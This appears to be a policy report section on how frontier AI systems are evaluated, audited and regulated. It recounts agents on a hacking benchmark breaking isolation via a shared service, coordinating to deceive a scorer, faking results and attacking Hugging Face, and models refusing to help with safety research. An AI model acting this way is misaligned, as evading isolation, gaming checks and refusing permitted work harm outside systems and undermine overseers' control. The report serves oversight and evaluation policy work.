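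Striking cases still help evaluators decide what to test. Anthropic argues that once researchers have seen an agent alter records or hide a code change, evaluators can measure similar failures and developers can build safeguards against them.

### What 628,653 samples showed

Järviniemi and colleagues collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 scenarios, randomly varying 12 details. They called six of the details strategic because those six affect what a goal-driven system would gain or risk by misbehaving. One was whether the system's goals conflict with those of the people in charge. The other six details included instructions to consult humans, the date, and the amount of irrelevant text.

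The 12 details together explained some of the variation in behaviour, and the strategic ones accounted for slightly more than half of that. The share was between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data. Giving a model a goal multiplied the odds of bad behaviour by roughly 1.5, as did giving it a conflict with humans. Telling it not to do things humans would disapprove of also had one of the largest effects. More capable models did not respond more to strategic details overall, though there was some evidence that they responded more to conflicting goals.

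UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* interprets the results as support for the claim that earlier one-off cases partly reflected genuine misalignment. The paper itself is rightly more cautious. A different choice of details would have changed the split. Whether the bad behaviour would achieve anything made little difference, which is some evidence that models weren't calculating the consequences, although the scenarios often signalled this only subtly. Some of the behaviour may also have been harmless. In one scenario, when recent Claude models failed to send an urgent email as instructed, it was often because they had asked the user to clarify the request.

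An agency can learn from a study like this which conditions make misbehaviour more likely. It can't use the rates to predict how often models would misbehave in an ordinary office, because the researchers had adjusted the scenarios to produce misbehaviour and some models said they suspected a test.

### A search for sabotage

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) looked for a more specific danger, that a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. Another model played the user and simulated the results of the assistant's actions. The researchers varied the purpose of the research, the task, whether the work would change the tested model itself, and whether the model worked alone.

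The study found no confirmed sabotage by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. An automatic grader flagged a few runs, but human reviewers checked a sample and judged them all to be false alarms. However, Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help, for example because they objected to reducing a model's tendency to preserve itself. Sonnet 4.5 even refused to help format descriptions of the study's scenarios. A test that counted only sabotage would have missed these refusals, which could also hold up safety research.

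To check how realistic the simulations were, the researchers asked models to tell simulated coding sessions from records of real work at AISI. On ordinary tasks, the best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios were much easier to recognise as simulated. Souly and colleagues also caution that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident it won't be caught.

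The study covered one danger and models from 2025, so its reassuring result can't be assumed to hold for other dangers or newer models. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

### How isolated agents came to attack Hugging Face

All of these scenarios tested one model at a time, but the most serious known failure of an AI test began when agents that were supposed to be isolated found one another.

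METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw, so many agents had impossible tasks. Each agent had its own sandbox, but they all got software from the same internal service, which did not keep their activity separate.

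On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task used the service to leave a message asking for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 had used this unsanctioned message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. OpenAI's scorer would have accepted those answers, but the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and wrongly concluded that the scorer would also check how the agents got them. Hundreds of agents then worked together on ways to deceive this nonexistent check. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

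The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of this work. About 700 agents joined, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been active on the board for some hours before the attack began. They seem to have wanted mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. In their written reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, but they joined because it might help the group.

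KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) says Hugging Face was the first to disclose it, on 16 July.

METR's account is the best available, but its investigators had only six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although copies of that model made up about 5% of the agents involved. METR found no sign that the model had lied in its analysis but couldn't rule it out. METR's agreement with OpenAI also excluded the company's safeguards and planned remedies from the investigation.

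### Which test could have foreseen it

Existing tests had separately shown most of the behavior involved. Hacking evaluations had found that models could carry out long attacks, and CAISI's transcript reviews had found that agents cheat. In March 2026, AISI had published a benchmark that measures whether an agent can break out of its sandbox. An evaluator who combined these results could have predicted that some agents given impossible tasks would look for a forbidden way out. But none of the tests showed what agents would do once they could communicate. A group of agents shared discoveries and divided up work, which a single agent couldn't do.

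A small pilot might also have missed the problem. Suppose one agent in 1,000 would start a message board. A pilot with 50 agents would have about a 5% chance of including such an agent, while a run with 20,000 would include about 20. Once one agent has started the board, the others only have to find it.

The clearest warnings came from OpenAI's own systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) notes that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. In late June an agent gained administrator access to the shared service, where others were already leaving messages. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI investigated, replaced the service with a fresh copy, and restarted its tests on 7 July. It had dealt with the flaw that gave agents administrator access, but agents could still leave one another messages.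 The most useful test at that point would have been a simulation with the same agents and a harmless message board.

### What a multi-agent test should specify

No official guide to testing groups of agents appears to exist. The requirements below are inferences from METR's findings.

| What to specify | What happened in July |
|---|---|
| Number of agents, and the budget for each | Tens of thousands ran at once, and some had budgets for several days |
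| Every service, file store and network the agents share | A shared service became the message board |
| Which tasks are impossible | Agents with impossible tasks began looking for general ways to cheat |
| Whether agents may cooperate, and on what | Agents took assignments from one another |
| Measures for the group, such as the share that joins a forbidden act | More than 90% of established board users joined the attack |
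| Records the agents can't alter | At least 7% of the transcripts METR reviewed contained faked results, all of them small trials |
| How to stop the whole group and clear what it shares | Messages remained after the agents that wrote them had stopped |

Evaluators could build a controlled version of the test by adding a scripted agent that proposes something forbidden but harmless, and counting how many other agents agree. They could then change one detail at a time, as in AISI's propensity study. For example, a person could make the proposal instead of an agent, or the task could be solvable.

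If 1,200 agents read the same board, their decisions can't be counted as 1,200 independent observations, because one persuasive message can influence them all. Running ten separate groups of 100 agents would show how much outcomes vary between groups. AISI's attempts cost about $10 each on average. At that rate, the 1,000 runs would cost about $10,000, though agents that work for days would cost far more.

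### Searching without a hypothesis

Even a good multi-agent standard would mainly catch another attack like July's. To find new kinds of risk, an agency also needs methods that don't start from a suspected harm.

The simplest method is open-ended exploration, in which evaluators give a system tools, time and little direction, then review what it did. In April 2026 AISI reported that it had put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform to see what it could learn about its surroundings. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed part of the institute's research timeline. Each important discovery should lead to a repeatable test. An agency should also reserve some staff time for reading randomly chosen transcripts, because automated scanners find only what someone has configured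 them to find.

Forecasts can show an agency where its understanding is poor. Before each round of tests, staff write down a range for each result, chosen so that they think it has a 90% chance of containing the result. Out of 100 forecasts, about ten should miss. If 30 miss, and most of those concern groups of agents, the agency knows where to explore next.

Warning signs published in advance serve a similar purpose. In February, *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) set out such signs for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* later rated the summer's incidents at Level 2 on the institute's own scale. Because the warning signs were published first, this is more credible than a prediction claimed afterwards. But the institute was judging its own warning signs, and it would be better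 for someone else to score them, counting false alarms as well as successes.

Tests during training can catch a tendency before the model is finished. A developer can run the same short set of tests on saved versions of a model every week and investigate any abrupt change. It can also search training records for behaviour it didn't expect, such as agents leaving one another messages. An outside evaluator normally sees only a finished or nearly finished model. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to have deeper access after serious incidents, so they can try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

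### Incident reports

Incident reports cover what actually happened, including things no tester imagined, but they depend on what the law counts as an incident. The text of California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), alters them or takes them without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
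- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition but has a shorter deadline (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

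| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| Who receives ordinary reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| What a report contains | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, whether it involved internal use | The same |

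New York's 72-hour deadline can allow a later report than California's 15-day one because the two start at different points. California's runs from discovery of the incident. New York's starts when a critical incident "has been" determined to have occurred, according to the governor's memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In effect, the clock starts once the developer has reached that conclusion, so a developer that took three weeks to decide would report later in New York than in California. Neither deadline helps if a company hasn't yet connected an attack to its own agents, as happened in July.

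The Hugging Face attack probably did not have to be reported under SB 53. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers the question far from clear, and notes that three of the four categories require actual harm. The fourth might apply, since ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, not deception. But the agents' attempts to falsify records were aimed mainly at an automatic scorer, and someone would also have to show a material increase in catastrophic risk. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that the attack did not trigger the law. California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company.

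A law meant to give early warning should cover serious near misses. It could require a report whenever an agent enters an outside system without permission, or agents communicate across a barrier meant to separate them, even if nobody is hurt. To help officials sort the additional reports, the law could borrow the two scales in METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), which cover how far an agent knowingly exceeded its limits and what it did to hide this.

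### Why a count is not a rate

The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) describes more than 300 real-world incidents in July, nearly twice as many as in June. An increase in reports does not by itself show whether AI is becoming more dangerous. The incidents come from the AISI-funded Loss of Control Observatory. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) argues for this kind of monitoring because laboratory tests may produce behaviour that never occurs in real use.

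Eastern Eye (2026) reports that the observatory finds incidents in posts on the social network X, mostly by software developers. It had recorded more than 1,600 incidents this year and considers that an underestimate. The trend is also uncertain. If people reported 1% of incidents on X in June and 2% in July, perhaps because the Hugging Face attack was in the news, the count would double without any change in how agents behaved.

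Growing use has a similar effect. Suppose agents caused 150 incidents in 10 million work sessions one month and 300 in 30 million the next. The count doubled, but the rate fell from 15 to 10 per million. Both figures matter, because the public faces twice as many incidents even though each session has become safer.

Developers could supply the missing denominator by reporting how many sessions their agents ran, with separate totals for internal use and for customers. A regulator could also require them to check a random sample of sessions each month with the same scanner, so the result wouldn't depend on who chose to post. The sample would have to be large. At 10 incidents per million sessions, a sample of 100,000 would contain one incident on average, while three million would contain about 30, enough to notice a doubling. Anthropic's search of about 481 million transcripts after its own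 incidents suggests a large developer could scan that many.

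## Who tests, who checks the testers, and how practice becomes a standard

When a developer scans its own records and reports how often its agents misbehaved, a regulator has to decide how far to trust the figure. The same problem affects every other measurement in a monitoring regime, and its severity depends on who runs the tests, who pays for them and what the developer lets the testers see.

### Four ways to divide the work

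Letting developers test their own models and publish the results is cheap and quick. They know the models best, can test them during training, and don't have to share secrets with anyone. California's SB 53 starts from this arrangement and takes its principle of "trust but verify" from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the California report recommended that developers disclose their risks, security practices and pre-release assessments, but it also described third-party risk assessments as essential. ARI quotes the California report's warning that transparency alone is insufficient because companies can distort public understanding, as happened with tobacco.

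SB 53 does not require outside audits. In an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Singer and colleagues describe the law as a first step and expect California to need more capacity for evaluation. They also argue that early choices, such as which companies the law covers and how detailed their safety frameworks must be, will shape the system for years.

A regulator can check a developer's results by rerunning a random sample of them. Suppose a developer publishes 40 results, and four make its model look safer than it is. A regulator that reruns eight results has a 61% chance of picking at least one of the four, and rerunning 16 raises this to 88%. The regulator would need the same model version and the developer's full settings to tell whether a mismatch came from a false result or a different set-up.

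Governments can also run the tests themselves. After its first year, AISI argued that state evaluators are uniquely able to use national security information in their tests. A private firm, for example, is unlikely to know which hospital systems a hostile state has been studying. The work is expensive, and the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* judges current US capacity insufficient. It proposes an enlarged centre with high-security computing facilities and specialist staff.

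Without a legal power to demand models, government testers also depend on the goodwill of both developers and foreign governments. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount a Politico report from September 2026 that the White House had asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI got its access back after 17 days. British ministers have resisted a testing law partly because Britain might lose access if it passed one, but this interruption happened without such a law. That weakens their argument but doesn't refute it, because American officials might have been less willing to restore access if Britain had passed one.

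The American centre, CAISI, also relies on voluntary agreements. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) announced an order on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* lists leading unclassified evaluations of hacking, biological and chemical risks among the centre's duties. The centre must also act as industry's main contact in government, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation, and help ensure American dominance of international standards.

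A government evaluator can therefore have interests of its own, even if it has no financial stake in a model. The centre's listed duties don't include publishing its results. It publishes some, including an assessment of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, but readers can't tell what it has chosen to leave out.

Private evaluators could do much of the testing if a public body accredited them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, which provides services for checking that AI systems are trustworthy. It valued the market at £1.01 billion in 2024 and forecast more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall. But independent third-party firms are a fairly small part of this market, and probably only a few of them could test a frontier model for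 dangerous abilities.

Testing is probably best divided among developers, a public body and accredited firms. Developers would run the full set of tests on every version, because nobody else can do so early enough. The public body would run the tests that depend on secret information and repeat a random sample of the others. Accredited firms would check the developers' records and test ordinary products, because there are too many for a government to test. Each party might assume another has checked a result, so the law should make a single body responsible for each test.

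### What access lets an evaluator conclude

An outside evaluator needs time, enough computing power to see whether scores level off, people who can read transcripts, and a version of the model with the safeguards off. The EU's Code suggests 20 working days for most evaluations, but METR had only six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack.

Much of the table below is inference from the ways in which tests have failed.

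| What the developer provides | What the evaluator can conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | How well the safeguards held against these testers on that date | What the model can do without safeguards |
| The unreleased model, safeguards off | The least it can do when someone tries hard to bring out its abilities | Whether it is holding back |
| The model's reasoning, and permission to train it | Whether further training reveals a hidden ability, and more about how it reached its results | How it behaves in real use |
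| Records of real use and internal work, and interviews with staff | How often known kinds of misbehaviour occur, and whether the company followed its own rules | Anything nobody recorded or thought to look for |

An evaluator with only the first kind of access can truthfully say it found no dangerous ability, and a press release can make this sound like proof that none exists. Every report should therefore state what access the evaluator had and which requests the developer refused.

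A similar problem arises if a developer keeps training a model after handing it over for testing, because the evaluator's results then describe a version the public never uses. A contract could require the developer to disclose every later change and let the evaluator repeat a sample of tests on the released version.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) explains that auditors who see more technical information can give better assurance but increase the risk of leaks. Using in-house auditors limits that risk but raises doubts about independence. As with usage data, outside auditors can reduce the risk by working on the developer's own computers, but the developer shouldn't be able to veto their findings. A fair compromise is to give the developer a week or two to identify trade secrets or dangerous details, and to have the regulator settle any disputes.

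Smaller evaluators can save money by sharing tools. AISI has released an Engineering Playbook that links to open-source code. A single researcher can use parts of it, and a new institute can model its whole testing platform on it.

### Who pays, and who accredits

An evaluator hired by a developer will want to be hired again. Even if every evaluator is honest, the developer can exploit the differences between them. Suppose a model is close to the legal threshold, and each evaluator has a 30% chance of clearing it. A developer that commissions five independent evaluations has an 83% chance of at least one favourable result, and can publish that one and withhold the rest. A regulator can prevent this by requiring developers to register every evaluation before it starts, or by choosing the evaluator for them.

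An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence for the second approach. Factories there used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) instead assigned auditors to some of the factories at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people re-measure a sample of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. An AI model's hacking ability is harder to re-measure than a factory's emissions, but a regulator could still assign testers at random and pay them from a levy on developers.

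The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, for the classified American tests. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. They would still depend on the Defense Department, so they would be less independent of the government whose threshold they were checking than of the companies.

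People also move between companies and the bodies that judge them. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has moved to Anthropic and another to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives SB 53 incident reports. One of its advisers is now at OpenAI. The report discloses all these moves, and they aren't evidence of bias. Requiring people to declare job offers and to stay out of decisions about a former employer for a year or two would be more practical than a rule against hiring anyone with industry experience. In such a small field, that rule would exclude many of the best candidates.

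An accreditation body checks that a laboratory is competent to do a particular kind of test, and the laboratory then tests products. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI help set the requirements for British evaluators and that the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) certify the firms that meet them. A general standard for laboratories, ISO/IEC 17025, already requires valid methods, estimates of uncertainty and checks against other laboratories' results. But AI testing has no accepted method yet, so an accreditor can't easily check whether a laboratory follows one.

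Accreditors could test performance instead. An accreditor might give each applicant ten evaluations to review, five with a planted fault such as a broken tool, a wrong answer key or a model that has memorised the questions. Someone guessing would classify at least nine correctly only about 1% of the time. Skilled people would have to be able to find the faults. If the planted faults were sandbagging models, the accreditor might have to fail everyone, since the specialists in Taylor and colleagues' study misclassified most of the models they examined.

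Voluntary rules for outside evaluations and their reports have also begun to appear. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent research organisations, published AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin and colleagues, 2025) lists what a developer's report on chemical and biological tests should contain, including how the test was built, how hard evaluators tried to get the model's best performance, and how people scored on the same test. A law could make either binding, or a regulator could reject reports that don't follow it.

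### The Illinois audits

SB 315, which became law in July 2026, will make Illinois the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Morrison Foerster). The first audits are due in 2028, so the state has little more than a year to find enough qualified auditors.

An audit can check whether a company followed its own safety framework, or whether the framework and the tests behind it were any good. The first is much easier, because an auditor can compare records with written promises. But a company with a weak framework could pass such an audit every year. To judge the tests themselves, an auditor would need the deeper kinds of access and an agreed method to compare them with.

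Annual audits are also infrequent for a field where test results go out of date within months. Auditors should therefore focus on how the company tests every model and check a random sample of its decisions since the previous audit.

### When several institutes run the same test

Even well-qualified evaluators may disagree. In November 2024 the international network now called NAAIMES held its first joint testing exercise, led by experts from the United States, Britain and Singapore. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for academic knowledge, abilities in several languages, and whether it invented facts when working from a given text. Small differences in method, and in how the model had been optimised to run, could change the results.

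In a larger exercise in 2025, institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts that covered five kinds of harm. People and a language model both marked the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the kind of harm, and the language model's marking was not equally reliable throughout. The exercise helped find weaknesses that an English test would miss. But where only one institute tested a language, nobody can tell how much of a difference in results came from the language and how much from the institute.

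To measure disagreement between institutes, they all have to test the same model on the same tasks. Suppose six institutes do this with 200 tasks and get scores of 52%, 55%, 58%, 61%, 63% and 71%. The average is 60% and the standard deviation is 6.7 points. If the tasks are independent, chance explains at most about 3.5 points, so differences between the institutes have a standard deviation of at least

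√(6.7² − 3.5²) ≈ 5.7 points

ISO 5725, a standard for measuring the accuracy of test methods, multiplies the overall standard deviation by about 2.8 to find how much two laboratories' results can normally differ. Here the limit is about 19 points. If a British institute scored one model at 60% and an American institute scored another at 70%, a regulator couldn't conclude from those scores that the second model was better.

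The six institutes could then exchange their full logs and change one setting at a time until they found the cause. They would probably learn more from this than from agreeing on another set of general principles. If the cause turned out to be the token budget, for example, the standard would need to specify that budget.

### From draft to law

A testing practice usually becomes a legal requirement in stages, though the stages can overlap.

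| Stage | What happens | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Draft guidance | A body publishes a method and invites criticism | NIST's drafts on benchmarks and TEVV-Athlon await final versions; its draft on uplift studies is out for comment |
| Trial | Several laboratories try the method and compare results | NAAIMES has held joint exercises, but not on every practice it recommends |
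| Consensus | Experts agree on a common text | NAAIMES finished its first guide in July |
| Formal adoption | A standards body votes on the text | ETSI has adopted security requirements for AI; ISO's red-teaming project has no published text |
| Citation in law | A law or regulator refers to the standard | The EU uses its Code of Practice for general-purpose models in the meantime |

AISI's October programme for technical best practice comes before all of these. AISI wrote it after the prime minister committed Britain in September to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. The programme identifies practices that developers urgently need, partly because risks now arise during a model's development. AISI proposes to work these practices out with industry, which makes developers more likely to adopt the results but also gives them influence over rules that may later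 bind them.

NAAIMES produced its guide quickly. Members met in San Diego in December 2025, published a list of agreed practices and open questions in February, and completed the guide in July. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) notes that the February consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including its draft on benchmarks. A draft can therefore shape international practice before it is finished. UK AISI reports that the network will next work on further guidance, particularly on agents.

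Formal adoption is slower because more people have to agree. A full ISO standard needs support from two-thirds of the participating national members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against it. This gives countries and companies outside the small group of AI institutes a chance to object, though large companies can afford to send more experts to the meetings.

Under the EU's AI Act, a standard gains legal force when it is cited in the EU's Official Journal, because a company that follows it can then presume that it meets the duties the standard covers. In 2023 the European Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI systems by April 2025, and the standards bodies missed the deadline. Those standards are for uses such as recruitment and medical devices, and would not settle how to test a frontier model's ability to hack.

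Legislators have moved faster than the standards bodies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American state bills and foreign laws repeatedly require developers to write a safety framework, publish it (often with redactions), and carry out a risk assessment. Evaluators still lack an agreed way to judge how well developers have met these requirements.

### The unpublished American framework

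The US framework for testing frontier models skipped the public stages. A White House official said the August deadline had been met, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The administration did not disclose the metrics or when companies would start using the framework, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

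Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the documents in August and sued on 1 September. Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) describes an early release of 132 pages that revealed very little. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials then declined to produce key documents despite an agreement in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the officials' letter of 30 October, which withholds 30 records totalling 60 pages. One of them is the seven-page framework itself, dated 31 July.

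Officials claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and cited a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information and the confidentiality of presidential and legal advice. Another 28 records identify "trusted partners", organisations cleared to use a covered model before its release. Officials say the names come from developers' confidential customer lists. These records begin on 25 June, so the government was apparently clearing partners more than a month before it finished the framework. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these reasons.

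The objections are about power as well as testing. Writing for Protect Democracy, Allen argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or outside experts. Two Democratic senators have asked how far industry influenced the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch an error. It also notes that the "trusted partner" label has no public criteria.

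Secrecy matters even though the framework is voluntary, because developers may not feel free to decline a test after what happened in June. The Commerce Department used export controls that month to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for more than two weeks. "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the result is, in practice, a licensing system.

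Some secrecy is justified, for the same reasons that evaluators keep some test items private. A developer that knew the exact threshold could also train its model to score just below it. techUK (2024) reported that AISI was keeping its methods and detailed results private to prevent manipulation. AISI has since published token budgets, statistical tools and results for named models, but it still keeps many of its tasks secret.

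The US government could likewise publish the stages of a review, their time limits, who makes each decision, how a developer can appeal, and how many models it has reviewed. None of this would help an attacker break into a system. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST, in consultation with the security agencies, publish the criteria for trusted partners. The partners' names could stay secret. The government could publish old thresholds after a year or two, when they would be of little use to a developer. Outside assessors with security clearances could check the parts of the tests that must remain classified and report to Congress.

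### Standards take years and models take months

ISO registered its red-teaming project in April 2025. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the hacking tasks that models can complete would have become about 19 times longer in the 20 months since. They would have become about 2.8 times longer in the seven months that NAAIMES took to get from its San Diego meeting to a finished guide. A faster process helps, but a token budget or a set of tasks can become obsolete even in seven months.

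Much of what belongs in a standard doesn't go out of date this way. In five years, evaluators will still need to keep the items used for tuning separate from those used in the final test, calculate uncertainty intervals correctly and record the model version. Formal standards can contain these rules and leave the tasks, budgets and thresholds to a separate technical annex. A named public body could revise the annex every six months, or sooner if, for example, a leading model scores above 90% or a published attack defeats most safeguards.

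This would give the body that writes the annex considerable power, since changing a budget can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. Developers could reasonably complain that the requirements keep changing, and the public would have less time to comment than on a formal standard. The body could limit these problems by publishing its reasons, allowing a few weeks for comments, and running both the old and new versions for one round so that long-term trends remain comparable. The old annex should stay in force until a new one replaces it, because otherwise a delay would leave no test in place.

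Shared software can spread a revision faster than a document can. Several national institutes already use Inspect, AISI's open-source testing framework, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest it could become the industry standard. If the annex came as code, all evaluators could switch to the new settings on the same day. But a mistake in the code would affect every result in the same direction, so comparing the institutes' results would not reveal it. A regulator should therefore have some tests repeated with independently written software.
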